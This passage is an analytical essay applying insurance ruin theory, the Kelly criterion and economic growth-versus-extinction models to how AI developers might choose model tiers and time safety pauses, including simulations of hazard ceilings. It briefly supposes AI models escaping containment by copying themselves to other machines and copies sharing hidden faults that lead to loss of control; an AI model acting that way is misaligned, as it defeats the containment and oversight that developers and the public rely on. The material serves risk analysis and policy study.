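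If a tier causes λ incidents a month and a fraction p of them are irrecoverable, its monthly hazard is h = λp. For example, an average of one incident a month, with one in 200 irrecoverable, gives the 0.5 percent above. A tier with more incidents can therefore be safer if a small enough fraction of them are irrecoverable. Frequent minor misconduct raises λ but may be weak evidence about p.

### How fast the hazard has to fall

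With any constant hazard rate above zero, the probability of survival approaches zero over time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of dangerous technology, shows that indefinite survival is possible if and only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. A hazard rate that falls towards some level above zero doesn't meet this condition.

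*Survival Strategies* (2008) works through a sequence that satisfies the condition. Each year's hazard is a fixed fraction b of the previous year's, so the total hazard over all time equals that of 1/(1 − b) years at the starting rate. With b at 0.6, surviving forever is as likely as surviving two and a half years at the starting rate. If a monthly hazard starts at 0.5 percent and falls by 2 percent each month, the total equals that of 50 months at the starting rate, so H is 0.25 and the probability of ever being ruined is 22 percent.

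Ruin can be certain even if the hazard falls every month, as an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner shows. In it, protective tools and policies reduce the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while dangerous technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. If technology is frozen (k = 0), the cumulative hazard is 1 in their units. If k = 0.5, it is 2. If k = 1.5, the hazard still falls all the time, but the cumulative hazard is infinite, so survival is impossible.

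This example complicates their case for faster progress. In their basic model, speeding up all technology together shortens the time spent in dangerous states, and permanent stagnation leaves a positive hazard that eventually causes catastrophe. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That is a good argument against stopping all technological progress permanently. But a pause for safety research holds back dangerous capability while protective work continues, and their basic argument doesn't cover such unbalanced change.

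The condition for indefinite survival is also a poor guide to a pause lasting a year or two. Suppose the hazard is 0.5 percent in the first month, half that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. These hazards sum to infinity, so ruin is certain eventually, but the probability of ruin in the first thousand years is about 5 percent, far below the 22 percent for the sequence that permits indefinite survival.

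### Heavy-tailed losses

Lundberg's inequality requires the probability of a large loss to fall at least exponentially with its size. Grandell notes that this excludes the lognormal and Pareto distributions, two common models of large losses. For such heavy-tailed losses, the average of e^(RX) is infinite for every positive R, so there is no adjustment coefficient, and a larger reserve no longer lowers the probability of ruin exponentially. *A characterization of ruin-inducing probability measures in a renewal risk model* (2026) offers another formula for the probability of ruin, which researchers can use to simulate these cases.

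For a large reserve, a theorem by the mathematician Noël Veraverbeke gives the approximate answer. In the notation of the insurance model, it is

ψ(u) ≈ (1/(θμ)) × ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from u to infinity.

Zachary (2014) explains why with a short proof in *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem*. Between one loss and the next, the reserve grows by θμ on average, so after n losses it is usually close to u + nθμ. The next loss causes ruin if it alone exceeds that amount. Summing these probabilities over n gives the integral, and other routes to ruin become negligible as u grows.

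If the chance of a loss larger than x is 1/(1 + x)², losses follow a Pareto distribution and average 1, the same as the exponential losses in the original example. The median Pareto loss is smaller, at 0.41 compared with 0.69, but about one in 121 is larger than 10, which is enough to wipe out the whole starting reserve. Only about one exponential loss in 22,000 is that large. To bring the probability of ruin down to 0.5 percent, the insurer needs a reserve of about 31 for exponential losses and around 1,000 for Pareto losses.

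A developer facing the Pareto losses could easily think itself safe. There is an 85 percent chance that none of its first 20 incidents is larger than 10, and most would look milder than in the exponential case. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty for AI risk in general, where analysts can't list every possible catastrophe and tend to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose writing and refining catastrophe scenarios, then having underwriters estimate the likelihood and damage of each.

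Heavy tails also remove most of the warning. With exponential losses, ruin usually follows a long bad spell. In the example, this spell typically lasts about 40 months, with losses about 20 percent more frequent and 20 percent larger than usual, so a developer has time to notice and switch tiers. With heavy-tailed losses, the reserve usually stays near its normal course until a single loss exceeds it. Asmussen and Klüppelberg (1996), in *Large deviations results for subexponential tails, with applications to insurance risk*, confirm that ruin comes from "one big jump". A rule such as "go back to the older model if the margin falls by half" would therefore protect against a long bad spell but do little about a single very large loss.

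Nobody knows whether losses from AI incidents have a light or a heavy tail. Containment may keep the tail light, since a model that can't reach the network can do only limited damage. But an incident that spreads, for example because a model copies itself to other machines, may grow in proportion to its current size, and such growth tends to produce heavy tails. If the newest tier is more likely to get past containment, the difference in the largest possible loss may matter more than any difference in how often the tiers misbehave.

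### Copies that share their faults

The basic ruin model treats losses as independent. That assumption is hard to justify for a developer running thousands of copies of one AI model, because the copies have the same weights and so the same weaknesses.

Adding copies leaves the probability of eventual ruin unchanged only if the copies fail separately, and they may fail together. Suppose the reserve is 10 units, and each copy brings in 1.2 units a month and causes an average of one loss a month, with an average size of 1 unit. The probability of ruin with one copy is 16 percent. Ten copies that fail separately have ten times the income and ten times as many losses, so the probability stays at 16 percent. If the same trigger makes all ten fail at once, losses are as frequent as with one copy but ten times as large. This has the same effect as cutting a single copy's reserve from 10 units to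 1, and it raises the probability of ruin to 71 percent.

Copies can also share a fault that makes them all fail more often, without making them fail at the same moment. Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel (2011), in *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks*, study insurers whose losses share one unknown parameter, which sets how often losses occur or how large they are. The parameter is random but keeps the same value throughout, and given that value, losses are independent. The overall probability of ruin is the average of the probabilities under each possible value, weighted by how likely that value is. For some values, average losses exceed income, and ruin is certain however large the reserve. As the reserve grows without limit, the probability of ruin therefore falls only to the probability that the parameter has one of those values.

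Applying this to copies of an AI model is a natural extension of their work. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a tier causes one loss a month, and a 10 percent chance that a hidden fault raises the rate to 1.3. With income at 1.2 a month, the faulty tier is bound to exhaust the reserve.

| Reserve | Ruin if the rate is 1.03 and losses are independent | Ruin if all copies may share the fault |
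|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 24% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

The average loss rate is the same in both columns. The shared fault makes little difference when the reserve is small, but accounts for nearly all the risk when it is large. Dutang, Lefèvre and Loisel find that, for a wide class of such models, the probability of ruin is approximately A + B/u when the reserve u is large (*On an asymptotic rule A+B/u for ultimate ruin probabilities under dependence*, 2013). Increasing the reserve reduces B/u but does not change A.

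Testing can make A smaller. Albrecher and colleagues also show that, for a parameter governing the size of losses, ruling out every value near or beyond the break-even point makes the probability of ruin fall exponentially with the reserve again. The same is true of the loss rate. If tests could establish that no fault raises a tier's rate above 1.1 losses a month, the probability of ruin would be at most 40 percent with a reserve of 10 and at most 17 percent with a reserve of 20. An older tier's longer record may help rule out some of the worst values.

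The developer could instead run the tier and watch for the fault, much as insurers adjust premiums in response to claims. But a sound tier would cause 12 losses a year on average and a faulty one about 16, and either count commonly varies by three or four from year to year. The developer would probably need several years of incidents to tell the two apart with confidence. *Decision-Centric Large Deviations for Data-Driven Capital Buffers in Ruin Models* (2026) addresses how large a reserve should be when an insurer has to estimate losses from limited data, counting both the chance of a misleading sample and the chance of bad luck afterwards.

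## Theory: the Kelly criterion and fractional Kelly

An insurer largely takes its risks as given and works out how big a reserve it needs, whereas a gambler has a fixed bankroll and chooses how much to bet. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of the bankroll to bet so that it grows fastest in the long run. The mathematician Edward Thorp later used Kelly's rule in blackjack and as a fund manager.

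Kelly's rule is only a partial guide for a developer choosing a tier, though the developer also accepts some danger in return for progress.

### The Kelly fraction

Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, starts with a coin that favours the gambler. Betting everything on every toss gives the highest average winnings, but a single loss ends the game, and over many tosses a loss is almost certain. Betting as little as possible minimises the chance of ruin, but also minimises the winnings. The Kelly criterion sets the bet between these extremes.

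Suppose a bet pays even money, and the gambler wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. Betting a share f of current wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Multiplying wealth means adding to its logarithm, and the average addition per bet is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

Growth is fastest where the slope of g is zero, which happens when p/(1 + f) = q/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly fraction,

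f* = p − q.

With a 53 percent chance of winning, the gambler should bet 6 percent of current wealth each time. Thorp calculates that wealth then takes about 385 bets to double. A larger stake slows growth, and growth stops when the stake reaches about 12 percent of wealth. Above that, wealth eventually shrinks towards zero, even though every bet is favourable.

If a win pays d units for each unit staked, the same steps give f* = (dp − q)/d, which is the edge (the average profit per unit staked) divided by the odds. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) compares several bets with the same 14 percent edge. The Kelly stake is 14 percent of capital for a bet that wins 57 percent of the time at even money, but only 2.8 percent for one that wins 19 percent of the time at five to one, because the second bet loses far more often.

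Investments usually have many possible outcomes, and their value changes all the time. For small changes x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. If an investment has an average return m and variance s² per year, and cash earns nothing, then putting a share f of wealth into it gives a growth rate of

g(f) = fm − f²s²/2.

The first term is the average return. The second is the reduction in growth from fluctuation, which occurs because recovering from a 50 percent loss takes a 100 percent gain. This reduction rises with the square of the stake, so it eventually exceeds the return. Growth is fastest at f* = m/s², where it equals m²/(2s²).

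### Staking part of the Kelly fraction

Now let the investor stake a part k of the Kelly fraction, so that f = km/s². Substituting this into the growth formula gives

g = (m²/(2s²)) × k(2 − k).

Half Kelly therefore keeps 75 percent of the maximum growth, and double Kelly earns nothing.

Thorp also gives x^(2/k − 1) as the chance that wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting level. If we treat the logarithm of wealth as a reserve, this is the insurance formula e^(−Ru) again, with R = 2/k − 1 and u = ln(1/x).

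| Part of the Kelly fraction staked | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever halving one's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 44% | 0.8% |
| Half | 75% | 12.5% |
| All of it | 100% | 50% |
| One and a half times | 75% | 79% |
| Double | 0% | 100% |

Near the peak of the growth curve, a small cut in the stake reduces growth very little and removes a lot of risk. A gambler at full Kelly has a two-in-three chance of doubling the bankroll before halving it, and at half Kelly the chance is eight in nine. In Thorp's experience, most people who try both strongly prefer half Kelly or something close to it.

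Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with a 14 percent edge, repeated 1,000 times.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth, as a multiple of the start | 17 | 8 |
| Runs that multiplied wealth more than 100 times | 166 | 1 |
| Runs that did not end ahead | 130 | 46 |
| Loss in the worst run | 98% | 85% |

A bettor can lose nearly everything even over a long series of good bets at the full Kelly stake. Half Kelly makes this much less likely, but it also eliminates almost all of the very large gains.

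### When the edge is only an estimate

The formulas assume that the gambler knows the true odds, which nobody does outside a few casino games. A gambler who overestimates the edge bets too much. The table shows three cases that Thorp works through, with growth rates scaled so that full Kelly earns 1 when the estimate is right.

| True edge | Growth at half Kelly | Growth at full Kelly | Growth at one and a half times Kelly |
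|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Equal to the estimate | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| One and a half times the estimate | 1.25 | 2 | 2.25 |

If a gambler's edge is half what he believed, he is betting double Kelly when he means to bet full Kelly, and he earns nothing. Thorp thinks that in markets, people are more likely to overestimate their edge than to underestimate it. If someone found a method by searching old data, part of its record may be luck, and when a method does work, imitators compete the profit away. Thorp used conservative estimates of the edge when he tested a sports betting system in 1994, and the system made a profit of $123,000 in 101 days on a $50,000 bankroll.

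In *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, Baker and McHale (2013) showed that a bettor who has only an estimated probability should bet less than the Kelly stake. Reducing the stake improved results in simulations and on tennis betting data.

The continuous case shows where the shrinkage comes from. Let the estimated edge be the true edge m plus an error that averages zero and has variance v. A bettor who stakes a part k of the estimated Kelly fraction then grows, on average, in proportion to

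2km² − k²(m² + v).

The errors cancel out in the first term, but squaring them makes the second term larger. Growth is fastest at

k = m²/(m² + v).

If the typical error is as large as the edge, v equals m² and the bettor should use half Kelly. If the typical error is a third of the edge, the best k is 90 percent. *Never Go Full Kelly*, an online essay that explains Baker and McHale's model, gives a rule of thumb of the same form.

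One commenter on the essay objects that someone who cares about the logarithm of wealth should bet full Kelly on their best estimate, however uncertain it is. Thorp's three cases support this. If all three are equally likely, wealth grows at an average rate of 1 under full Kelly, compared with 0.75 under either of the other stakes.

The two positions agree once it is clear whether the estimate has already been corrected. Baker and McHale start from a raw estimate, and high raw estimates tend to be too high, so they shrink the bet. If a bettor has already lowered the estimate to allow for this, shrinking the bet again would slow growth. The remaining reason to bet less is then a preference for avoiding large losses.

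### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that growth is only one thing an investor might want. Ziemba, replying to Samuelson's papers and letters, describes three investors Samuelson invented to show this. Each can buy an asset that is equally likely to turn a dollar into $4 or 25 cents.

| Investor | Value placed on wealth w | Share of wealth invested |
|---|---|---|
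| Harriet | −1/w | 22% |
| Dick | ln w | 50% |
| Tom | √w | 100% |

Dick is the Kelly investor. Harriet invests a little less than half as much, and her preferences match half Kelly exactly when asset returns are lognormal. If Harriet copied Dick, she would be worse off by her own standards, even if she repeated the investment thousands of times. Samuelson also pointed out that no run of bets is long enough to guarantee that the Kelly investor does well.

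Ziemba accepts both points, and his simulation is an example of the second. Thorp's formulas show how long "the long run" can be. An investor whose wealth grows at 10 percent a year under full Kelly needs 80 years to be 98 percent sure of being ahead.

In a reply that Ziemba endorses, Harry Markowitz, another economist, pointed out that the growth-maximising portfolio will, with probability one, eventually move ahead of any slower-growing one and stay ahead. Markowitz thought this justified saying that it does better in the long run, but conceded that it doesn't tell a person with a finite life and bills to pay what to buy. He had a stronger argument against betting more than Kelly, which brings larger swings and almost surely no more growth. Tom, for example, has a growth rate of zero, but he wants the highest average of √w, and by that standard he is choosing correctly.

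So Samuelson was right about the principle, and the replies show what an investor gives up by wanting something else. The replies also depend on a long series of bets. A pause might last a dozen months, and ruin in any one of them ends the series. A developer therefore can't appeal to the long run, and would need some other reason to adopt logarithmic utility.

### What a developer would be staking

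Kelly bettors avoid ruin because they always keep some of their wealth back. Ziemba describes an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80 percent chance of at least doubling, a 19 percent chance of breaking even and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5 percent of wealth, though Pabrai invested 10 percent. A Kelly bettor who had to invest all their wealth or none would have refused, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No possible gain can outweigh that, even if the chance of losing everything is only one in a billion.

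Loss of control over AI is a bet of this second kind, because a developer can't stake 10 percent of humanity's future and keep the rest safe. A developer with logarithmic utility would therefore reject any avoidable chance of ruin. If people could do all the research without AI, and background hazard were zero, this developer would never run even the oldest tier, however long the research took. The Kelly criterion doesn't provide an acceptable hazard rate to write into a policy.

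Because of background hazard, even switching everything off carries some risk of ruin. Every option therefore has an expected logarithmic utility of minus infinity, so this measure can't rank them. One solution is to give ruin a very large but finite penalty. As the penalty grows, differences in the benefits stop mattering, and the best option is the one with the lowest probability of ruin, which means the lowest cumulative hazard H. This is similar to Kelly betting because each month multiplies the probability of having survived, just as each bet multiplies wealth, and the logarithm of the survival probability is −H.

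Recoverable losses fit Kelly's framework better. A developer could treat its safety margin as the bankroll and run fewer copies as the margin shrinks, just as a Kelly bettor stakes less after a loss. This rule does little against a single very large loss, because it reacts only after the margin has fallen. Thorp warns investors about the same problem with borrowed money. In October 1987 the American stock market fell 23 percent in a day, too fast for anyone who had borrowed heavily to reduce their position in time.

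Betting theory also suggests how much to reduce each copy's exposure when copies share faults. If a gambler has a 6 percent edge on each of two independent coins and bets on both at once, Thorp's formulas give a stake of almost 6 percent of the bankroll on each. If the coins always land the same way, the stake falls to 3 percent on each, because the two bets amount to a single bet.

### An illustration: the share of the workload

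During a pause, the closest equivalent to a stake may be how heavily the developer uses its newest and most dangerous model. The derivation below is an illustration and doesn't come from the betting literature. Let f be the fraction of its full workload that this model carries, from zero to one. At full workload, the model has throughput r and tier hazard h. Its hazard is proportional to its workload, so the hazard at fraction f is fh.

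First, suppose throughput is also proportional to f. The job of W units then takes W/(fr) months, and

H = (W/r)(h + b/f).

Like running fewer copies, running a smaller share of the workload only prolongs the exposure to background hazard. The best f is therefore 1, the full workload, if the research is worth doing with this model at all, and 0 otherwise.

The answer changes if extra work brings diminishing returns, for instance because copies duplicate one another's experiments or queue for the same human reviewers. Suppose throughput is proportional to √f, so that doubling the output takes four times the workload. Then

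H = (W/r)(h√f + b/√f).

Raising f increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

f = b/h,

capped at one. At that share, the model's hazard fh equals the background hazard. (This is the earlier result for a hazard elasticity of 2, with the developer adjusting the workload instead of the model.) The formula resembles the continuous Kelly fraction m/s². The numerator is the reason to stake more, which here is the danger of delay, and the denominator is the danger in the stake itself.

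The next table shows both assumptions applied to the newest of the three invented tiers, with its monthly hazard of 2 percent, a background hazard of 0.5 percent and 24 units of research.

| Share of full workload | Ruin if throughput is proportional to f | Ruin if throughput is proportional to √f |
|---|---|---|
| An eighth | 16.5% | 6.2% |
| A quarter | 11.3% | 5.8% |
| Half | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| All | 7.2% | 7.2% |

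Under diminishing returns, the best share is 0.5/2, or a quarter. This brings the newest tier close to the middle tier, which had a 5.4 percent chance of ruin at full workload. If background hazard were 2 percent or more, the newest model should run at full workload under either assumption.

The square root is a convenient guess, and nobody has measured how research output rises with workload across many copies of a model. If the first copies work independently and later ones get in each other's way, the proportional case would apply at low workloads and something like the square root at high ones. The developer would need to compare b with h only at high workloads.

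The practical case for half Kelly doesn't carry over to this illustration. In betting, halving the Kelly stake reduces growth by a quarter, while doubling it eliminates growth entirely. Here, using a multiple k of the best share raises the cumulative hazard H above its minimum by a factor of (√k + 1/√k)/2, so halving the share and doubling it each raise H by 6 percent. A developer that wants to run its model at half of b/h therefore needs separate evidence that it has underestimated h.

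### How much risk a benefit can justify

If the developer only wants to minimise the probability of ruin, it doesn't need to decide how bad ruin is, because tier hazard and background hazard are chances of the same loss. It would need a utility function to weigh ruin against other goods, such as economic growth.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) weighs economic growth against extinction risk for AI as a whole. In the simplest version, running advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. Society chooses how long to run it and then lives on the resulting income. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and it is about 6 in the United States today. Society should stop when that value reaches the growth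 rate divided by the risk, which is 10 in this example.

How soon the value of a year of life reaches 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, the value rises by one each time the natural logarithm of consumption rises by one, so going from 6 to 10 requires a 55-fold increase in consumption. That takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. With Harriet's utility function, which has a risk aversion of 2, a 57 percent rise in consumption is enough. Society then stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction.

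If the annual risk is 2 percent, growth divided by risk is 5. The value of life is already above that, so society shouldn't run the AI at all, whichever of these utility functions it has.

With logarithmic utility, a Kelly bettor accepts no chance of ruin, yet a one in three chance of extinction can be acceptable in Jones's model, because the two assign different utilities to the worst outcome. A Kelly bettor who loses everything has a utility of minus infinity. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and gives life a positive value, so extinction is a large but finite loss that enough growth can outweigh. Someone who says "we should be Kelly bettors about AI" could have either version in mind, and the two lead to opposite recommendations.

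A second version of the model asks what one-off risk society should accept to deploy AI permanently.

| Risk aversion | 10% annual growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or more, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption justifies little extinction risk. Longer lives justify far more risk because, as Jones explains, deaths avoided are in the same units as extinction risk, so their value doesn't diminish as the value of extra income does.

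Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. He notes that many people regard the first as worse, which would call for more caution. One variation on his model therefore values population by its logarithm, as a Kelly bettor values money. In an example where AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, using the logarithm lowers the tolerated risk from 52 to 36 percent, and a more sharply curved function lowers it to 8 percent. The variation still gives extinction a finite score. The tolerated risk also depends on whether population is measured in people or billions of people, because changing the unit adds a constant to the logarithm. That dependence is hard to defend in a rule about extinction.

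*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an EA Forum post, adds a pause for safety research to Jones's model. AI brings 30 percent growth at a 1 percent annual risk, and a six-month pause before deployment lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if utility flattens slowly as income rises and either society gives the distant future a lot of weight or the research achieves the larger reduction. If utility flattens faster, society would run the AI for a shorter time anyway, so making it slightly safer does less good. The gains from pausing reach about 3 percent of the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4 percent. The original estimates of the ideal pause length contained a coding error, and the author has since posted corrected code that favours pausing in some cases.

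Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with an AI takeover that either kills everyone immediately or brings growth of 30 percent. At a risk aversion of 2, with future welfare discounted at 3 percent a year, society should accept a risk of only about 1 in 100,000. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 45 percent.

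Jones's limit at the same risk aversion is thousands of times higher, so risk aversion can't explain the gap between the two papers. Most of the gap comes from the value each puts on being alive. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. Putting Jones's 6 into their formula raises the tolerated risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 8 percent. Jones bases his figure on what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of death, which is at least observed but may be a poor guide to how people value the survival of humanity.

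Even a developer that accepted the stricter limit couldn't apply it directly to the choice of tier. With a background hazard of 0.5 percent a month, the cumulative risk passes 1 in 100,000 within the first two hours of the pause, whether or not any model is running. Such a limit is a reason not to build a dangerous system when the alternative is safe, but here every option exceeds it, so the developer still has to find the one with the lowest cumulative hazard.

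## Simulations: at what capability to stop, and what waiting costs

The calculations so far have mostly taken the hazards and the amount of research as given. But safety research is supposed to lower later hazards, so a developer also has to decide at what capability to stop and how long to wait. Gan's simulation usually favours stopping early, with a weak model, while Bostrom favours moving quickly to a powerful system and pausing just before deploying it. They differ mainly over how dangerous it is to hold a powerful model while people study it, and that danger also matters to a developer choosing a tier.

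### How the simulation works

Gan follows one laboratory from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. At full speed, the laboratory spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Its computing power doubles every six months.

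Capability grows faster when the laboratory puts more computing power into research, and when a better model does the research. Quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed. With the same computing power, the final model does research ten times as fast as the first. Progress is therefore slow for a year and then very fast, and F does not reach one half until month 15 of 18.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later model. The hazard rate is

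[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S),

where h(F) is the state hazard of operating a model of capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Extra computing power speeds up this learning only modestly. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half rises with the square root of the amount. Moving everything into safety research, a 20-fold increase, makes learning 2.7 times as fast.

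Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The group estimates that development at full speed would take 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Its proposed safety-case regime, a system of outside assessors and risk caps, would reduce that chance to about 40 percent. If the leader stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan adds his own assumptions, such as an even split between state and step hazard.

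The 40 percent figure matters most. Gan treats the safety-case regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, then calculates how productive safety research must be to give that result. Each month of research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The simulation's safety productivity is therefore derived from a forecaster's guess about a regulation.

### What a month of waiting is worth

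Suppose the laboratory is considering a short pause, after which it would resume the same path with more safety knowledge. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, m the monthly rate at which safety research lowers later hazard, and w the monthly hazard of the model the laboratory holds while it waits. A month of research saves mA and a month of waiting costs w, so the net saving is

mA − w.

Only state hazard counts towards w, since development has stopped.

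At the start, the cumulative hazard A is 1.386 (a 75 percent probability of catastrophe), m is 0.086 and w is 0.00235. Pausing initially lowers the hazard at a rate of 0.119 − 0.002 = 0.117 a month, and a one-month pause lowers the probability from 75 to about 72 percent. Later months lower the hazard less because less of it remains to remove. A twelve-month pause lowers it by about 7.5 times 0.117, to 0.511, which brings the probability to 40 percent. Gan chose m to give this result.

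The value of a month of pausing turns negative at month 15.9. By then, A is about 0.93 by Gan's formulas, so two thirds of the danger is still to come, and a month of research would save 0.08. But the laboratory's model now has a hazard of about 8 percent a month, about 35 times the initial level, which cancels the saving. If the laboratory moves the computing power it used for capability research into safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7.

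A developer with several tiers could instead stop at month 15.9, switch off its newest model and run one from the start of the period. On Gan's numbers, the old model's hazard would by then be below 0.1 percent a month, because the accumulated safety knowledge protects it too. A month of pause would again be worth about 0.08. This works only if the newest model is harmless while switched off and the old one is just as good at safety research. In Gan's basic scenario, safety research is equally productive at every capability, but if stronger models do it better, the developer has to compare tiers again.

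### Choosing a tier and a stopping point together

The value of a month also indicates how long to run each tier. Gan doesn't make this calculation, and the inputs here are illustrative. The calculation uses the three invented tiers from earlier and a background hazard of 0.5 percent a month that ends with the pause. It assumes that A starts at 1.386, that each unit of research lowers later hazard by 2 percent (so m = 0.02r), and that tier hazard and background hazard stay constant.

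Continuing is worthwhile while mA exceeds h + b. The developer should therefore stop when the hazard still ahead has fallen to

q = (h + b)/m.

| Tier | Length of pause | Hazard still ahead at the end | Probability of ruin, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 84 months | 0.26 | 50% |
| Middle | 41 months | 0.12 | 33% |
| Newest | 14 months | 0.16 | 39% |

Research lowers A at rate m, so reaching q takes ln(1.386/q)/m months. Multiplying this time by h + b gives the hazard during the pause, and adding the q that remains gives a total of q(1 + ln(1.386/q)). This total rises with q, so the tier with the lowest hazard per unit of research is still the best, even when the developer chooses how much research to do. The developer should stop after about 124 units with the middle tier but after only 84 with the oldest, because each unit from the oldest tier adds more hazard.

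### When it pays to develop further first

A laboratory might do better to build a stronger model before pausing if that model would make safety research more productive, or if what it learns from weak models won't apply to strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities by simulating a 12-month pause in which the computing power used for capability research goes to safety research instead.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Catastrophe if it starts in the best month |
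|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Better research and fading knowledge make a noticeable difference only in combination. Better research alone doesn't justify waiting, because the laboratory would pass through dangerous stages without knowledge it could have had. Fading knowledge alone moves the best date by two months and gains almost nothing.

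Even then, the laboratory stops well short of the strongest models. By Gan's formula, capability at month 9.2 is about 18 percent of the way from the first milestone to the last. Safety research is 22 percent more productive there than at the start, and less development remains during which its results can fade. Together, these two effects leave the laboratory with 39 percent more useful knowledge from the pause at every later stage. In Gan's slower scenario, where full-speed development takes 36 months, the best pause with both effects present starts at month 26.1, when capability is about a quarter of the way to the last milestone.

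### How a ceiling changes the permitted dates

A monthly ceiling on the hazard rate applies before, during and after the pause. The laboratory must also reach each capability milestone no more than 12 months late, or a rival could overtake it. The next table applies both limits to the case in which research improves and early knowledge fades.

| Monthly ceiling | Pause needed if it starts at once | Permitted starting months | Best permitted month | Probability of catastrophe |
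|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 35.5 months | None | None | – |
| 15% | 23.5 months | 13.5 to 15.8 | 13.5 | 32% |
| 30% | 16 months | 8.5 to 16.7 | 9.2 | 27% |
| 50% | 10.5 months | 0 to 17.2 | 9.2 | 27% |

With a 15 percent ceiling, a 12-month pause that starts before month 13.5 doesn't produce enough lasting knowledge to protect the final models. A laboratory that stops after month 15.8 has already exceeded the ceiling. The ceiling therefore makes the laboratory hold a more capable model than it would otherwise choose, and the probability of catastrophe is five percentage points higher than under the 30 percent ceiling.

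### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

A regulator can guarantee both limits only if safety research is productive enough. In Gan's basic scenario, the ceiling is 4.9 percent a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.84 halvings. With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.94 months, so the laboratory needs at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

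That minimum is too optimistic, because a laboratory can't put all its resources into safety research and also develop new models. Gan therefore works out a feasible plan in which the laboratory does only safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same capability research takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety. This plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Nobody has shown whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

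At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, and customers get no service for 30 months. If half of the early knowledge stops being useful by the end, the same plan needs a productivity of 1.07, more than the scenario assumes. The 0.57 and 0.69 thresholds are the same whether the starting probability of catastrophe is 25, 10 or 5 percent, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

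A ceiling can increase risk if safety research is unproductive. In one set of simulations, Gan makes safety research half as productive and rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. A laboratory that slows down just enough to obey the ceiling finishes 25 months late, and its risk rises to 82 percent. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, it finishes 52 months late with a 95 percent risk. The risk rises because even a low monthly hazard adds up over such long periods. Without the rescaling, the ceiling at half productivity lowers risk from 94 to 88 percent, but the laboratory still misses the deadline by a wide margin.

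### Making capability research use older models

Gan also simulates the AI Futures Project's proposal that AI research use only older models. He sets the lag at 21 months instead of nine so that this rule, like the alternatives, delays development by a year. The next table shows how each rule changes the 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

| Rule | Change at the assumed safety productivity | Change if safety research achieves nothing |
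|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares: 7.7% for capability research, 25% for safety | −59 points | +5.4 points |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | −55 points | −4.9 points |
| 12-month pause with all computing power serving customers | −12 points | −3.6 points |
| Capability research uses models 21 months old | −7 points | +16.8 points |

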